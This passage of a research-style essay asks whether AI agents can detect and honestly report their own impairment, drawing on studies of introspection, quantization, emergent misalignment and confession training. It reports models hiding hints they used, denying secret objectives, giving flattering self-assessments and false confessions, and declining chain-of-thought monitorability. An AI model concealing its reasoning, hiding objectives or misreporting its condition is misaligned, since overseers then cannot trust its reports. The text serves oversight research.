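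With the simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than it chose that answer with no hint. The increase ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points. With the hints that required calculation, the largest increase was 5 points, and models that used the hint generally showed their working. Dhoot notes that the experiment can't show whether a model that ignored a difficult hint was unable to solve it or just less inclined to.

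Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot measured this by comparing accuracy with reasoning to accuracy when the model had to answer immediately. Most models needed to write out their work to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when models could have used a hint silently, they usually mentioned it, and the concealment rate never exceeded 30% for any combination of model and task. But they didn't need to mention it, and Dhoot warns that training models against monitors could remove this openness. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that chain-of-thought monitorability was substantially lower in GPT-6 Astra than in its earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

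The argument is also of limited use for diagnosis, because it implies that the trace will contain the steps a task requires, and the cause of a fault is not one of those steps. The agent in the stock example needed to write down 480 to do the subtraction, but it could do this without detecting or recording that the number was wrong.

A fault should therefore leave evidence in the trace when it affects something the agent has to write down. Examples are a wrong total carried through a long calculation, a misread tool result that later steps rely on, and a plan built around an outdated web address. The reader will find the wrong value or action, but the agent probably won't have noted that it is wrong.

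A fault that affects a single quick choice may leave no evidence except the choice itself, because an agent can recall a wrong fact, lean towards Yes or pick the wrong tool without writing any reasoning about it. Missing context is also easy to overlook. The agent can't describe text it never received, although someone with the full history may notice that the reasoning ignores part of it. A serving bug or heavy quantization might fill a trace with odd words and careless slips, but these don't identify their cause. A healthy model can also write confused reasoning when a problem is too hard for it, so a confused trace doesn't by itself show that the agent has degraded.

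## Whether a model can sense its own impairment

Damaged weights change the activations that a model uses as it writes, so in principle a model could detect a fault in itself even if nothing in its context mentions one. Researchers have tested this by altering models internally in known ways and asking them whether anything has changed.

### Four criteria for introspection

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspection only if it meets four criteria. Suppose an operator has quantized an agent's weights to 4 bits and the agent reports that its weights have low precision.

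- The report must be accurate. This one is, but the same report from the 16-bit version would be false.
- It must be grounded, meaning that a different internal state would have led to a different report. An agent trained to call itself a 4-bit model would do so at 16 bits too.
- The link between state and report must be internal. An agent that infers compressed weights from spelling mistakes in its own answers does not meet this criterion.
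- The model must have a metacognitive representation, which means that it registers being in the state before it reports it.

Lindsey illustrates the last criterion with a thought experiment. Researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It starts with the usual "I am thinking about" and adds "love" because the stimulation favours that word. The answer is true and has an internal cause, but the model had not recognised anything about itself before writing the word. Similarly, damage that made an agent more likely to write "broken" could produce a correct report of damage by accident.

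Lindsey looked only for indirect evidence of metacognitive representation, by asking models whether they noticed an unexpected thought. A tendency to write "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes" to that question, so answering correctly requires a further step.

### Concept injection

His main method, concept injection, puts a known pattern into a model's activations and checks whether the model reports it:

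1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it replies. Subtract its average activations for other words. The remainder is a pattern that represents bread.
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers may inject thoughts into the model's activations. Ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and writes its reply, add the pattern to its activations at one layer. (A model passes each token through a stack of layers, often several dozen.)
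4. Repeat the question with nothing added, to measure false alarms.

A second model graded the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before mentioning the concept. The last condition excludes cases where the tested model could have noticed the word in its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Some unreleased versions, trained to avoid refusals, often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the model did not say yes more often.

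A model can sometimes detect a change in its own activations, but several of Lindsey's other results suggest that it would be much worse at detecting damage. When he added random patterns, which probably resemble damage more than a word's pattern does, Opus 4.1 detected none of them until he made them much stronger, and then it reported an injection in only 9 of 100 trials. Strong injections also disrupted the reports. When he injected "vegetables" at high strength, the model answered that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". A severe fault could likewise harm the model's ability to report it.

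A model may also deny a change that is visibly affecting it. After the concept "ocean" was injected into Opus 4.1, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without first explaining concept injection, which is closer to how an operator who suspects a fault would question an agent. The model answered yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% with one, but only 2 of the 50 replies with an injection suggested that it had recognised the injected concept. This result is much weaker than the 20% success rate from the experiment in which the prompt explained concept injection.

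### How an internal change becomes a report

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the task harder to pass by luck and traced how three small models performed it. Each prompt contained ten labelled words. The researchers either injected a concept at one of the words or made no change, and the model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". They scored the model's preferred answer before it had written anything, so it had no output of its own to read. Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time.

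| Model | Injections located correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |

These are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and the results depended heavily on the labels. Llama's false-alarm rate was 87% with shuffled digits but 3% with letters in order. The location figures are inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts each model had located best in earlier trials. When they injected random patterns of the same size, the models did worse than chance.

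The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. Attention heads are components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found two groups:

- A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported a change at all.
- One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named.

To separate the two roles, the researchers ran each model without an injection but replaced the outputs of both sets of heads. They set the gate heads' outputs to those produced by an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs to those produced by an injection at another. The models named the word indicated by the router heads in about 38–40% of trials and the word indicated by the gate heads in 3–5%. In another test, they injected a concept but reset the gate heads to their normal outputs. The models then answered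 "none" much more often, even when the router heads still carried the injection's location.

The models located some concepts more easily than others, and the size of the change explained only part of the difference. For the easy concepts, the main change in the gate heads' inputs was 8–22% larger, and the heads were 20–80% more sensitive to it. A large change could therefore go unreported because these heads don't respond to it. The study covers only injected concepts, and nobody has shown that the same heads respond to damaged weights.

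### Models that cannot tell they are quantized

Izawa and colleagues tested real impairment in their study of anosognosia in compressed models. They made 8-bit and 4-bit versions of four models (Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B) using three quantization methods. RTN rounds every weight to the nearest available value, while GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose values that degrade the model less.

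The researchers asked each version whether it had been modified internally, whether its weights were quantized, and whether each weight had 16, 8 or 4 bits. Each question had 240 variants, which differed in wording and in the order of the options, and each model answered every variant three times. The models had to answer without reasoning first.

No model could consistently identify its own state. Even the 16-bit versions were often wrong, so the researchers looked for changes in the answers as precision fell. The answers did not change meaningfully between 16 and 8 bits. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported being quantized more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B answered much as before, and results differed widely between quantization methods. The researchers attribute the shifts to general deterioration in the models' answers.

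Many of these versions had little impairment to notice. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 8-bit Qwen3-8B did as well as the original. A model like this could fail to recognise that it had been quantized and still be right to report that it works properly. Other versions were badly damaged. Qwen3-32B fell from 69.1% to 25.8% when RTN quantized it to 4 bits, yet its answers about quantization, averaged over the methods, barely changed.

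The researchers then showed each version one of its own answers to an ordinary benchmark question and asked again. This did not consistently help. To find out why, they looked for traces of quantization in the text and the activations.

For the text, they had the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions answer the same 3,000 questions. They fed the answers to the 16-bit model and trained a simple classifier on its activations to identify which version had written each answer. The classifier was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. For Gemma, it recognised 48% of the 4-bit answers but only 30% of the 8-bit ones. A single answer therefore contains very little evidence of quantization, although tests that pool many answers can detect it.

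They gave all three versions identical prompts and trained a classifier to tell the versions apart from their activations at the last token. Before the first quantized layer, the classifier performed at chance because the versions were identical up to that point. Immediately after that layer, its accuracy was nearly 100%, and it stayed above 80% through to the end of the model.

### Present in the model but missing from its reports

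The quantized models contained clear information about their own condition but could not report it. A model can contain such information without having any way to turn it into an answer. The classifier could identify the condition because the researchers had trained it on thousands of labelled examples from all three versions. Ordinary training does not reward a model for learning to do the same.

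Izawa and colleagues added one small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model and trained it to state the correct number of bits. All three versions received identical prompts, so only their internal differences could guide the answer. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and eventually reached 100%, including on wordings not used in training. When the researchers used three identical 16-bit copies instead, accuracy never rose above chance, which confirms that the adapter was using a real internal difference.

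But despite its score, the adapter had only learned to attach the right label to particular patterns, and could not recognise quantization in general. It had trained on GPTQ versions in which each group of 128 weights shared a scaling factor, and its accuracy dropped sharply when the group size changed. On 8-bit versions made with AWQ or RTN, it always answered "16-bit". Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not fix the problem. The trained models also became more likely to call themselves abnormal or quantized when running at 16 bits, even though they were neither.

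The researchers also trained the 16-bit models to judge which version had written an answer. Accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38% when the models saw one answer at a time, but they picked out the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time when they saw answers from all three versions side by side. They could recognise severe damage when they had healthy output to compare it with, but a degraded agent asked about itself normally has none.

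These results come from models of up to 32 billion parameters that answered without reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that larger models, or models allowed to reason about their condition, might do better.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) offers a clue about how a model becomes able to report information. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. The training examples showed only choices. In a separate conversation, the researchers then asked the model to state how much each feature mattered.

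Partway through training, the model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden preferences, but its stated preferences correlated at only 0.25 with those it acted on. With further training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. By then, it relied on preference information stored five or six layers earlier than before. The researchers suspect that a model can put information into words only if that information is stored early enough for later layers to use.

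The researchers also compared the internal components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. Across 32 pairs, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. If this pattern held more widely, the similarity could show whether a report is grounded without anyone judging its content. So far, the finding covers only preferences that the researchers taught the models. Storing information in early layers can't be enough for a model to report it, since quantization leaves a clear trace from the first quantized layer and models still fail to report it.

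### Asking for a number

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' ratings of their own states, on a scale from 0 to 9, with readings from activation probes. They tested eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and trained probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They followed each model through 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn they asked the model how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then removed the question and answer so they would not affect later turns.

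The ratings depended on the models' internal states. When the researchers pushed the activations along the direction that an activation probe measured, the matching rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 cases (eight models times four states). But the ratings did not reliably distinguish one state from another. Each rating was most strongly associated with its own activation probe in only 9 of 32 cases, compared with about 8 expected by chance. On a finer measure, the ratings were slightly more associated with their own state than with the others. A model's rating of itself also correlated with its rating of the user, nearly as closely as with its rating of "the assistant", which is another name for itself.

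Asking for a rating also changed the state being measured. A rating question shifted the activation probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much, so the emotional subject was not the cause. Where ratings and activation probes agreed significantly, the score before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, while the score after it explained 14%. Removing the question from the conversation keeps it from affecting later turns, but the rating still describes the state after the question.

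The larger models' ratings were no more specific to the state being rated than the smaller models'. However, the activation probes may measure the emotion in the text rather than a separate internal state, and the probe score taken after the question may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. The study also used only one wording for each state and ran every model at 4-bit precision.

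The lack of specificity is a serious problem for diagnosis. If an agent's rating of its focus falls from 8 to 4, something inside it may well have changed, but the rating doesn't establish that its focus changed, or that the change came before the agent was asked.

### The dispute over privileged access

Researchers disagree about whether introspection has to give a model information that an outsider lacks. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) argue in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that it doesn't. They call a self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The state can influence the report through the model's own output.

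Comșa and Shanahan give one example that fails this definition and one that passes. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not have done, and was most likely an imitation of human writers. In the second, they asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of tokens is, was high or low. When the setting was low, Gemini gave the correct answer, with the explanation that its recent responses had been consistent and unsurprising. They accept this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting shaped the text and the text led to the answer.

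It fails Lindsey's criteria because the model could have reached the answer by reading its own output. Siyuan Song and colleagues (2025) also hold that genuine introspection requires privileged access, meaning better access to the model's states than an outsider has. Izawa and colleagues report that Song's team found that models' guesses about their own temperature changed with the wording of the prompt and were no better than their guesses about another model's temperature.

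There is some evidence of privileged access elsewhere. An outside reader could not have detected Lindsey's injections from the text. Zou and colleagues also cite work by Felix Binder and colleagues (2025), in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models that had received equivalent training to predict it.

The looser definition is reasonable for deciding what to call introspection, but the stricter one is more useful for diagnosis, because an agent's report adds nothing if a healthy model could reach the same conclusion from the same transcript. In quantized models, the activations hold information that the transcript lacks, but the models tested could not use it without special training.

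### Examining a copy with tools

A model can do much better when it has instruments. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) damaged copies of four Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In the 27-billion-parameter copy, they overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random values about 200 times as large as normal, and the copy could no longer solve any of the test problems. They then gave the undamaged model access to the copy and told it only that some values were corrupted. It could run code to inspect and change the copy's weights, read the copy's activations, and test the copy on practice problems up to 20 times. It could not retrain the copy or look at the original weights.

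The model first wrongly concluded that the fault was in the early layers, because the copy's activations grew enormously from the first layer to the last. Its tests on the practice problems showed that its first repairs didn't work. It then compared the largest weight in each of the main output matrices with that matrix's median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other.

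After finding the fault, the model reduced every extreme weight in that matrix, and in 19 others, to 15 times the median. In a final test, 16 answers changed from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. On 200 new problems, the copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers later applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55%. So the diagnosis was correct, but the unnecessary changes to the other matrices undid much of the repair.

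The smaller models failed with the same tools. The 2-billion-parameter model made no repair. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models submitted changes that left their copies at 0%, even though their own tests had shown the changes did not work.

In the successful case, which the researchers describe as a model repairing a damaged copy of itself, the model doing the examination was healthy, so its own activations could not have revealed the fault. It learned about the damage from code output and test results in its context. Its diagnosis would therefore fail Lindsey's internality criterion, though the researchers' description makes it sound like self-awareness. An engineer or an unrelated model could run the same comparison and get the same ratio of 1,397. The damaged copy could hardly have run it, since it often lost the numbers in a problem and either stopped partway or repeated itself.

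In other sessions, the 27-billion-parameter model examined its own weights to find out why its answers so often ran out of space. It still relied on testing, even with itself as the subject. It read its activations, edited a late layer, and found that the edit made its answers worse. It eventually chose a small change to layer 8, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In eight later sessions, the researchers added a check on problems that the model could not otherwise use. The model withdrew its edits in five of them, and the best of the other three raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

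These methods work only if the measurements can detect the damage. The researchers used severe damage because weaker noise did not break the 27-billion-parameter model, and a weight 1,397 times the median is easy to find by comparing the matrices. Quantization or a harmful fine-tune changes many weights slightly and may leave no such outlier, so a model with the same tools would need a different measurement or a healthy reference.

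## How much weight a self-report can bear

When an operator asks an agent whether it is working properly, the agent will usually say that it is. The argument against relying on this answer has four steps:

1. An observation is evidence of degradation only if a degraded agent is more likely, or less likely, to produce it than a healthy one.
2. A self-report has to pass through the system under suspicion.
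3. That system may have no access to the fault, like the quantized models that couldn't tell how many bits their weights had. The fault may have damaged its ability to report. Or it may simply repeat an answer it learned in training.
4. A degraded agent is then about as likely to say "I am fine" as a healthy one, so the operator learns little from hearing it.

A garbled self-report is a partial exception. If an agent answers in gibberish when asked about its condition, the gibberish is good evidence of a fault, but any other question would have produced it too.

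The first step is a rule of probability. The others depend on the model and the fault, and the evidence on them is mixed.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of an observation is how much more probable it is if the agent is degraded than if it is healthy:

likelihood ratio = P(observation if degraded) / P(observation if healthy)

The updated odds of degradation are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

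Here is an invented example. An operator thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent has degraded. Healthy agents of this kind say "fine" 98% of the time, and degraded ones say it 94% of the time. Among 1,000 such agents, the answers would be:

| | Says "fine" | Admits trouble | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Healthy | 882 | 18 | 900 |
| Total | 976 | 24 | 1,000 |

Of the 976 agents that say "fine", 94 are degraded, so that answer lowers the chance of degradation from 10% to 9.6%, with a likelihood ratio of 0.94 / 0.98, or 0.96. Of the 24 that report trouble, 6 are degraded, so that answer raises the chance from 10% to 25%, with a likelihood ratio of 0.06 / 0.02, or 3.

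An admission of trouble can be stronger evidence than "fine" because it is rarer. "Fine" could be strong evidence of health only if degraded agents seldom said it, which would require self-reports to catch most faults. An admission can be strong evidence of degradation even if most degraded agents never make one, as long as healthy agents make one even less often. If healthy agents in this example admitted trouble only 0.2% of the time, degraded agents would be 30 times as likely to admit it, and an admission would raise the chance of degradation to 77%. The self-report would still miss 94 of the 100 degraded agents, so an operator could use it as an extra alarm that takes little effort to add, but not to confirm that an agent is healthy.

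Asking the agent again doesn't help much. If ten answers of "fine" were independent, they would lower the chance that it is degraded to 6.8%. But an agent that repeats a trained answer gives it for the same reason each time, so the tenth answer adds almost nothing to the first.

### False confessions

An agent's admission of a fault is weak evidence if healthy agents also make it. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often three ordinary models confessed to traits that nobody had trained into them, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed to four of these traits on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. The difference between the models is large, though the individual rates are imprecise because there were only 40 questions per trait. Some of the confessions may also be true, since an ordinary model may occasionally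 invent a citation.

If a model often reports a fault when it is healthy, its reports are weak evidence, even if it reports every real fault. Suppose a model reports every fault it has but also reports one 20% of the time when healthy. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.2, or 5, and a report raises the probability of a fault from 10% to 36%. If the false-positive rate is 2.5% instead, the ratio is 40 and a report raises the probability from 10% to 82%. An operator therefore needs to know how often the healthy version of the same model reports a fault when asked the same question.

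A detailed confession isn't necessarily more reliable. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had learned from a harmless teacher and had no hidden quirk, but still produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession. Its supposed goals shared a theme of maximising engagement and data, and the details came largely from the wording of the question. The Replit agent's claim that it had destroyed every version of the database was also specific and false. A leading question such as "what did you break?" invites false confessions, because a confession is the natural reply whether or not anything is broken.

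### Generic self-descriptions

There is good evidence that models give generic answers when asked about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would do this 0% of the time in every subject.

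Across all the evaluations, the correlation between models' predictions of their own behaviour and their measured behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models could see the exact test questions. But the models predicted just as well (0.28) when asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves. The average of other models' answers about themselves was a better predictor of a model's behaviour, at 0.35.

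Nisbett and Wilson made much the same comparison with people and also found that the outsider's guess is as good as the insider's report. This holds even when both can see the insider's past results. Blandfort and Pawar gave models their own measured results on other parts of an evaluation, and gave the same results to a separate model acting as an analyst. The analyst's predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at 0.28, while the models' own predictions correlated at 0.19.

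The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models put their own rate 15 percentage points lower than the rate they gave for AI agents in general. The study detected no improvement in self-knowledge in larger models, although it could have missed a small one.

Blandfort and Pawar suspect that models learn a shared picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that ordinary training never rewards a model for tracking how it tends to behave. They did not test degradation directly, because they compared different situations rather than healthy and damaged versions of one model. Still, if a model's self-description fits other models about as well as it fits the model itself, it is unlikely to change when a fault affects only that model.

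One proposal is to ask a model about AI agents in general, rather than about itself, when nobody can measure its behaviour, on the grounds that the answer is equally accurate and less biased. That may help someone forecast what a new model will do, but it doesn't help with diagnosis, because the answer isn't about the particular agent that may be faulty.

### Self-assessment after harmful fine-tuning

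Some self-reports change with behaviour. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced this effect in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They trained some copies on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the effect by training the same copies on correct answers or secure code.

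At each stage they measured two things on a scale from 0 to 1. For behaviour, they gave the model 320 provocative prompts, took ten responses to each and had another model score the most harmful one. For self-assessment, they asked the model whether it was harmful or harmless, good or evil, honest or dishonest and so on, without showing it any examples of its behaviour. The averages for the copies trained on trivia were:

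| Stage | Harmfulness of behaviour | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Before fine-tuning, the harmfulness of the models' behaviour averaged 0.07, and their self-ratings were also near zero. Across all 15 versions, behaviour and self-rating had a rank correlation of 0.79. Part of that correlation probably reflects the large difference between the original models and the damaged ones, which is easier to track than small differences. Still, the self-ratings were informative about behaviour, even though the models made them without seeing their own output.

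In the second row, the repair brought behaviour less than halfway back to normal, while the self-ratings fell most of the way back to normal. The gap came from the two smaller models, since the full-sized one largely recovered. An operator who relied on a smaller model's self-ratings would have stopped the repair too early.

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that even the initial signal depends on the model's training data. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on a different kind of bad material. They showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

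| Fine-tuned on | Chose the misaligned description | Questions with a harmful answer (worst of ten runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports or bad medical advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The copy trained on security advice gave harmful answers to more questions than any of the three copies that identified as misaligned, but it chose the aligned description every time.

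The last column makes all six look worse than a user would find them in a single conversation. A model that gave a harmful answer one time in ten would give at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 65% of questions, because 1 − 0.9^10 is 0.65. The insecure-code copy may therefore have behaved well most of the time, which makes its self-description less absurd. This explanation is weaker for the other two.

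Showing these models their own answers didn't correct their self-reports. The researchers gave the copy trained on insecure code one of its real answers and an invented alternative, and asked which it would be more likely to write. It picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was harmful. The copy trained on financial advice picked 99% of its most harmful answers.

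An operator wouldn't know in advance which kind of fault an agent had. Suppose these six faults were the only possible ones and equally likely, and a healthy model always chose the aligned description. A faulty model would choose it about half the time, so seeing that choice would lower the estimated chance of a fault from 10% to about 5%. That is much better than in the invented example, but about half the risk would remain.

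The three copies that called themselves aligned reported some misalignment when asked to rate it on a finer scale, from 0 to 1. They averaged 0.28 to 0.41, against 0.04 for the original model. Without that baseline, a rating of 0.3 could look reassuring. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise found that self-reports after harmful fine-tuning were generally inconsistent with those of the original model. A self-report is therefore more informative if the operator has a record of the healthy version's answers to the same question.

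### The persona account

A model that can't detect its own quantization can still report its own bad character. To explain such reports, Weckauff and colleagues draw on the persona selection model, a theory that Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah set out in 2026. According to this theory, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its training text, and later training settles it into one of them, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on harmful advice is evidence that the assistant is a character who gives such advice, so the model shifts towards a malicious character.

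When someone asks this model whether it is misaligned, it can answer as a malicious character would. That answer is correct, but the model could give it without having observed anything about itself. The same change produced both its self-description and its bad advice.

The theory explains the other three copies less well. The researchers suggest that training on insecure code, security or legal material may have strengthened the traits that lead to harmful behaviour without much affecting those that shape self-description. A preliminary look at the activations is consistent with this, because the patterns for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly unrelated in every copy. But nobody has identified which feature of the training material separates the two groups. A partial repeat on Llama 3.1 70B produced the same split, with 76–95% of choices misaligned in one group and 1–14%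 in the other, so it isn't unique to Qwen.

If the persona account is right, self-reports should reveal some faults better than others. Malicious characters are common in fiction and on the internet, and they have a recognisable way of talking about themselves. A model whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits, or whose serving software sometimes drops the most likely token, has no familiar character to imitate, so it will probably keep describing itself as a normal assistant.

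### Stated confidence during a run

Operators can also ask the narrower question of how likely the agent is to complete its current job. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult research questions by searching the web and state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The agents could make up to 80 tool calls per question.

At the final step, stated confidence separated successful runs from failed ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, better than any measure the researchers computed from the models' token probabilities. Halfway through the runs, no measure averaged above 0.60, and at 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

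Early confidence seems to be less informative mainly because agents keep changing direction. On one of the three test sets, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% as it tried different searches, then jumped to 85% when it found the right man. The early figures were about searches it later abandoned. After the last change of direction, confidence became steadily more informative.

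Suppose an operator flags every run in which confidence is below 90%. Halfway through, this catches 96% of failures, but only 64% of the flagged runs fail, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end, it catches 76% of failures, and 88% of the flagged runs fail. These averages imply that the likelihood ratio of a flag is about 1.1 at the halfway point and about 4.5 at the end.

An agent's stated confidence also has to be compared with its actual success rate. At the halfway point, the agents were 77% confident on average but succeeded 31% of the time. An operator can't read "77%" as the probability of success, although ranking runs by confidence can still be useful.

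On TerminalBench's coding tasks, by contrast, where agents run commands in a real computer system, confidence at the halfway point had an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78. The researchers point out that a command can change files in a way that constrains every later step, whereas a failed web search only wastes time. Agents also changed direction less often on these tasks.

For research tasks, the researchers recommend letting the agent finish its run, then starting again if its confidence is low. This gave higher accuracy for the same number of steps than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dropped.

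The study had no degraded agents, so all of these results concern failure prediction. To detect degradation, an operator would have to compare an agent's average confidence over many similar jobs with its average during a reference period, and assume that the fault had not also affected how the agent judges its work.

### Training agents to report on themselves

If models don't report their faults because nothing in training rewards it, developers could start rewarding it. OpenAI has trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, and the method missed few cases of misbehaviour. Separating the rewards matters because a model that is penalised for admitting a mistake will learn not to admit it.

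Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used a simpler method, self-report fine-tuning, in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. They tested it on long agent tasks whose instructions gave it a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more, and told it not to reveal that objective.

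The ordinary model denied having a secret objective every time. The trained model nearly always admitted having one, and falsely confessed in only 0–1% of the runs without one. Its F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of confessions that are true, was 0.98, against 0 for the ordinary model.

Figures this good would remove the problem in the invented example by making both answers informative. With a detection rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an admission would raise a 10% suspicion to 92%, and a denial would lower it to 0.3%.

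But the secret was a sentence in the model's context. The model could already read it, and training only made it willing to repeat it. In another experiment, the researchers used questions so hard that the model confidently believed a wrong answer, and trained it to call that answer false. The improvement in honesty mostly disappeared. When they instead trained the model to report its mistaken belief, much of the improvement returned. The method therefore seems to teach a model to say what it believes, but an agent that confabulates already believes, as far as anyone can tell, that it is fine. The researchers acknowledge that a model might acquire an objective in training without being able to put it into words.

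Confidence is easier to train, because every finished job provides a correct answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state at each step the probability *c* that it would complete its task. Once the outcome *Y* was known (1 for success, 0 for failure), the confidence part of its reward was:

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

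An agent gets its highest average score under this rule by stating its true probability of success. If it succeeds 30% of the time, stating 0.3 earns an average score of 0.79, while stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

On recorded runs from two text games and a shopping site, training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. But a formula using only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86 on the same runs and beat the trained agent in both games. Some signal remained after Hathidara corrected for these two factors, so training had added something.

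He then trained the agent on live runs of one of the games, ALFWorld, and separately measured two abilities that a single score combines. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, and did so from its first step. It showed no clear improvement at telling a successful attempt from a failed attempt at the same task. In the other game, TextWorld, this second ability improved somewhat, but only in the first few steps.

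Diagnosis depends on the second ability, because an agent that can identify hard tasks may still be unable to tell whether it has become worse at them.

### Whether the skill survives the fault

A trained self-report is still a product of the agent's weights. Quantization, a bad fine-tune or a serving bug can affect the agent's ability to report on itself along with its other abilities, and the operator would then be relying on accuracy figures measured before the change.

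Self-reports learned in training may become unreliable when the agent changes. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour and found that the training also changed that behaviour, so the models' predictions partly described how they had behaved before. A later fault could similarly make a trained report out of date. An agent that learned to say "80%" for a certain kind of job might continue to say it after its real success rate had fallen to 50%. Later training can also make models less willing to confess. *AuditBench* (2026) found that models admitted their hidden behaviours less often after researchers trained them not to. The adapter that learned to name a model's precision often failed when the quantization method changed, which suggests that training an agent to report one kind of damage may not enable it to report another.

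One way round this is to keep the reporter separate from the agent. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest persona in an adapter that is switched off during ordinary work. This keeps the honesty training from harming the agent, but the adapter still runs on the agent's weights and shares any fault in them. Li, Phuong and Tan went further by having one copy of the model carry out a run and questioning a different, trained copy about it. The second copy detected secret objectives almost as well as when the same copy did both, though it recovered fewer of their details. A healthy copy doesn't share the agent's faults, but it has only the transcript to go on, so its report is an outside observer's account rather than a self-report.

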